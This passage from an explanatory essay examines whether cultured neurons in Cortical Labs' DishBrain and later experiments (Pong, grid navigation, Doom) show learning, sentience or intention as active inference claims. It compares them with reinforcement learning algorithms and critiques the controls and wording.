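The agents do differ in how they get their goals. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to come across a reward before it can learn to seek it, and in a large puzzle it might never do so by chance. The modellers gave the inductive agent its goal from the start, but they could equally have given a model-based reinforcement learning agent its reward function. Friston and colleagues suggest Z-learning, a method from the control theorist Emanuel Todorov, for agents that learn their intended states instead. Much like Q-learning, it estimates from experience how good each state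 is.

### Reinforcement learning agents on Pong

Some of the same researchers later compared reinforcement learning with the neurons in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025). They tested three widely used algorithms on a simplified Pong: DQN (a form of deep Q-learning), A2C and PPO. They ran each algorithm 150 times for 70 rallies each time, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. The cultures significantly increased their average rally length within 70 rallies, but none of the algorithms did. All three algorithms overtook the cultures when given tens of thousands of rallies.

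So the algorithms could learn the game, but they needed much more practice than the neurons. This is evidence that the neurons learn differently from these particular programs. It is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because all three algorithms are model-free. An earlier version of the study, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), noted that other researchers had proposed model-based methods for learning from less experience, and suggested including modified algorithms in future comparisons.

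Friston and colleagues also changed how they describe the cultures. The 2023 abstract says that neuronal networks learn structured behaviours "in the absence of reward or reinforcement". The 2025 abstract says only that the networks "reorganize activity to demonstrate structured behaviors" in a structured environment, which leaves open whether reinforcement plays a part.

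## Do neurons in a dish behave as the paper says?

The Pong simulation imitates an experiment that connected living brain cells to a computer running the game. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan's team took some of the cells from the cortex of mouse embryos and grew others from human stem cells. They placed roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells on each chip, where the cells formed connections and began to fire spontaneously. The team called the whole system DishBrain.

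The chip has about 26,000 electrodes. The team recorded from 1,024 of them but used only eight to stimulate the cells. They chose which electrode to pulse according to where the ball was relative to the paddle, and raised the pulse rate from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. Elsewhere on the chip, the team marked out two sets of "motor regions". The paddle moved up when the first set was more active and down when the second was. The cells' random layout did not match this arrangement beforehand, so the network had to reorganise its firing to control the paddle.

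After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. After a miss, stronger pulses came from random electrodes at random times for four seconds. Four seconds of silence followed, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. The team expected the cells to learn to hit the ball to avoid the random pulses.

### Did the cultures learn?

Kagan's team analysed 399 sessions of 20 minutes each. Nine mouse cultures played 101 of them and eleven human cultures played 138. The rest were controls: 80 sessions on chips that held culture medium but no cells, 42 in which living cells moved the paddle without information about the ball, and 38 in which computer-generated noise moved it.

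The team compared the average rally length in the first five minutes with that in the last 15. Rallies became significantly longer only in the mouse and human cultures, and in the later period both did better than every control group.

The chips without cells were an important control because an electrode can pick up a stimulation pulse and register it as a neuron firing. In pilot work, the team found that their method of screening out these pulses was failing, and they replaced it before the main experiment. If stray pulses had still been moving the paddle towards the ball, the chips without cells should have improved too, but they showed no improvement.

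In the first five minutes, the human cultures did significantly worse than the mouse cultures, the empty chips and the computer noise, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The team suggests that this start may reflect poor control of the paddle or a kind of exploration. By the end, the mouse cultures produced more long rallies (over three hits) than all three control groups, but the human cultures produced significantly more than only one of them, the computer noise.

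The 239 sessions with playing cultures came from only 20 cultures, so the evidence is also narrower than the number of sessions makes it look. Kagan's team did not randomise the experiments, and the people running them knew which condition they were testing, although the team concealed the conditions where possible before the final analysis. The evidence for learning within a session is still good, but the team found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start afresh each time.

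### Noise, silence and no feedback

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. Some cultures received the original feedback. For others, the team replaced the noise after a miss with silence of the same length, after which the ball restarted in a random direction. A third group got no feedback, and a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and carried on.

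Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly during a session. Late in the session, they had the longest rallies relative to their activity at rest. The cultures that received silence came second, and those without feedback came last.

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* suggests that a miss followed by silence still led to uncertainty, because the ball came back in a random direction. This would reconcile the benefit of silence with the theory, even though silence itself is very easy to predict. On this interpretation, noise plus a random restart should teach the cells more than a random restart alone, because the combination is more unpredictable, and the cells did learn more with both.

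But in the silent condition, the team removed both the noise after a miss and the burst of regular pulses after a hit. The cultures with the original feedback may have learned more because of the noise, the pulses, or both. A condition with the pulses but without the noise would have helped to separate these explanations.

The team also measured the information entropy of the cells' firing, roughly how varied it was, as a stand-in for surprise. It rose after the noise, as they had predicted. This is weak support for active inference, because random stimulation would probably make firing more varied on almost any theory. When they adjusted for the number of spikes, entropy rose even more after silence, which produced less learning than the noise did. Kagan's team describe these results as supportive but not conclusive.

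### The argument over "sentience"

The paper's title and conclusions drew more criticism than its data. In comments that the Science Media Centre published in October 2022, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work "super cool" but unsurprising, and described what the cells did as simple circuit responses. Five months later, *Neuron* published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter from 30 researchers. They objected to the central claim that a single layer of cortical neurons could display "intelligent and sentient behavior", and argued that the widespread negative reaction among scientists was legitimate. According to the letter's declaration of interests, two of the 30 wrote it, and the other 28 were "signers" who commented on the draft.

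Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant the words to be "deflationary". They said they had used "sentience" as a technical term, as the active inference literature uses "surprise" and "belief". They also pointed out that other researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They denied overselling the work but accepted that they had left out some earlier research, and they agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate. They proposed that papers include glossaries, and "Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour", which appeared nine months later, has one.

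Kagan has kept to this deflationary position. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Kagan warns against saying that the cells like playing, and compares this to asking whether a computer likes a learning program's reward function.

The reply answers the charge that the authors believed their cells could feel. It doesn't settle whether the cells were sentient in the technical sense, partly because the 2022 paper contains two standards. That paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, and the cultures plainly met that definition. But it also says that sentient behaviour requires a system to infer how its actions will influence the environment. This second standard is much harder to meet, and it is close to the definition Friston and colleagues adopted in 2023. Longer rallies show that the cells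 adapted, but not that they predicted anything.

### How the wording changed

The abstract of the 2025 version is more cautious about the cultures than the abstract of 2023:

| December 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Basal cognition and sentient behaviour "are emergent properties" of cell cultures and neuronal networks | "Key definitions" of both "may arise as emergent properties" |
| Networks "spontaneously learn structured behaviours in the absence of reward or reinforcement" | Networks "reorganize activity to demonstrate structured behaviors" |
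| Cultures "spontaneously learn to play Pong" | Cultures "modulated activity to improve gameplay in a simplified version of Pong" |

Kagan's team measured a change in activity and an improvement in rallies. The new description of Pong is closer to these results than "learn to play Pong", which suggests a competence that the cultures never reached. The first change in wording is harder to interpret, since definitions do not emerge from cells. Friston and colleagues presumably mean that cultures may come to satisfy the definitions.

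The rest of the abstract is nearly the same. It still says the simulation is of the experiments with neurons, and still uses it to distinguish reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour. The suggestion that the cultures are sentient but not intentional comes from the body of the 2023 text, and neither abstract states it.

### From the simulation to the cells

Friston and colleagues base this suggestion on comparing the cultures with their two simulated agents. Like the abductive agent, the cultures produced short rallies, typically after a few minutes, so the authors treat their behaviour as sentient. But the cultures never went on to play fluently, which the inductive agent did, so the authors write that "one might argue" their behaviour was not intentional.

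The abductive agent matches the cultures only loosely. Friston and colleagues did not fit their model to recordings from the cultures or check whether it produced the same spread of rally lengths. The games also differ, because the cultures' ball set off in a random direction after every miss, so it would not have followed a fixed loop like the one built into the simulated agent's model.

The cultures also apparently had to relearn the game in each session, whereas nothing in how the simulated agent learns would make it forget overnight. A model could include forgetting, but this one leaves it out, even though it is one of the clearest facts about how the cultures learned.

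Even an exact match would not show that the cells worked in the same way, since a reactive system could produce the same rallies. Kagan's team describe one plausible mechanism. The regular pulses after a hit might strengthen whichever connections had just been active, while the noise after a miss might disrupt them, so connections that led to hits would tend to persist. A blog post from The NESS (2022), a sceptics' society, gives much the same account, in which predictable stimulation reinforces random firing that happens to go in the right direction.

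This mechanism may be one way for neurons to reduce free energy, as Kagan's team suggest. But a network that learned like this would not need to predict the consequences of its options before "choosing" one. By the definitions in "Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour", its behaviour would be reactive.

Outside the paper, the best evidence for its view comes from experiments led by Takuya Isomura, one of its co-authors. Isomura's group stimulated cultures with mixtures of signals from two hidden sources, and the neurons came to respond selectively to one source or the other. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* cites a 2023 study by the group as showing that the theory can quantitatively predict changes in neurons' activity and connections. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls it the most direct evidence yet that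 cultures perform this kind of inference.

These cultures, however, had no paddle to move, so their responses didn't affect the input they received next. The experiments are therefore evidence about how neurons infer the causes of their input, not about how they select actions. They don't show whether the behaviour of cultures is sentient or merely reactive.

DishBrain does contain one hint of prediction. In the caption to a video of a culture playing, Kagan's team point out that the paddle often moves to where the ball will end up before the ball has bounced off the far wall. If this happened more often than expected by chance, it would be much better evidence of anticipation than rally length. But the caption gives no statistics, and a paddle that wanders up and down will sometimes arrive early by luck.

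### Does weak play rule out intention?

The other half of the suggestion, that the cultures lacked intentions, relies on the fact that they never played fluently. But a system with a goal can still play badly if it receives poor information or has clumsy controls, and the cultures had both problems. Their eight stimulating electrodes gave them a very coarse picture of the game. Kagan's team had wanted to use more electrodes, but the hardware could not control more of them independently in the layout the team needed.

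The experimental setup affected how well the cultures played. Across three pilot studies, the experimenters gave the cultures progressively more detailed information about the ball, and rallies were longer in the third study than in the first two. The paddle controls were also crude. When one motor region was naturally much more active than the other, the paddle tended to drift in one direction, and cultures with a strong imbalance never did better than the control groups.

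Even fluent play would not have shown that a culture had intentions, because the culture could have played well in DishBrain by simply following the ball, as an agent could in the simulation. Friston and colleagues describe their abductive agent as playing fluently on the easier of their two boards. Fluency therefore distinguishes their agents only when the game requires looking well ahead, and they do not show that DishBrain's version required this.

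*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a large study from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, gives a better idea of how strongly performance depends on the interface. The task for the 26 cultures was to steer a simulated agent to food on a six-by-six grid. The stimulation indicated whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or elsewhere (to the right or behind). The agent went forward, turned left or turned right depending on which of three regions of the chip was most active compared with its usual level.

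Zhou and colleagues varied six features of the stimulation, such as its strength and frequency, and tried 1,296 combinations over about 4,000 hours. They retested the 64 most promising and found that 12 consistently produced learning. With good settings, the cultures scored 3.6 times as much as a replay of spontaneous activity in one run of 150 steps, and 5.6 times as much when five runs of 30 steps alternated with two-minute rests. The cultures also beat the DQN algorithm by 18% and 25% when it had the same number of steps to learn from.

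The programs that translated between the game and the cells did not change during a trial, so they could not have done the learning. The scores come from the best settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, and some of those will have scored well by luck. However, Zhou and colleagues had tested the shortlisted settings on different cultures from the ones used in the first round. Over the five runs, agreement between the agent's moves and the smell also increased with the best settings and decreased with the worst. It stayed roughly flat on chips without cells or when the researchers scrambled which region controlled which move.

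So the same kind of tissue can learn or fail to learn depending on how researchers stimulate it. DishBrain's modest rallies may be due as much to its eight electrodes as to its neurons, so they are poor evidence that the cells lack intentions.

But Zhou and colleagues did not find evidence of intentions either, or even of prediction. An agent could reach the food simply by turning towards the smell and going forward when the smell is ahead. This rule would produce agreement between smell and movement. After each step that earned a reward in the game, the cultures received regular bursts of pulses, and after all other steps they received random stimulation. The researchers call the regular bursts "reinforcing", and reinforcement is at least as natural a description as the avoidance of surprise.

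### The Doom demonstration

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video in which about 200,000 human neurons on a chip played Doom, a 1993 shooting game set in a maze of corridors. Doom seems to require more planning than Pong, but the neurons played it poorly. According to Scientific American, their character wandered about, met enemies, fired its weapons clumsily and often died.

The training also differed from DishBrain's. The cells again received structured stimulation after good moves and noise after bad ones, but Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the system, added software that learned too. According to the project's documentation, DOOM Neuron's *PPO training*, one program learned which patterns of stimulation to send to the cells, and another learned to convert their firing into actions in the game. Cole trained the system with the reinforcement learning algorithm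 PPO.

This makes it hard to tell what the neurons contributed. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two ways of computing with cultures. In one, feedback changes the connections between the cells, as in DishBrain. In the other, called reservoir computing, researchers leave the connections alone and train a separate program to extract useful information from the cells' responses. Cole's system could work either way, or both ways at once.

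*The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) reports a warning in Cole's notes that the program reading the neurons "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to play the game itself and bypass the cells. For the video, Cole therefore used a very simple version that only added up the cells' spikes, with different weights for each action. In the *doom-neuron* project notes, Cole argues that the cells must be doing the learning, because the system learned nothing when their spikes were replaced with random spikes or none.

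That test shows that the system needed the cells' spikes, but not that the cells learned. With no spikes, the simple program has nothing to add up, so it cannot favour any action. Random spikes carry no information about the game. Real neurons respond to stimulation, so their spikes can carry such information even if their connections never change. The software on either side could then learn to use them as a relay. Scientific American reports that the combined system did better than the algorithm alone, but a culture that transformed its input in a useful, fixed way could also produce that result.
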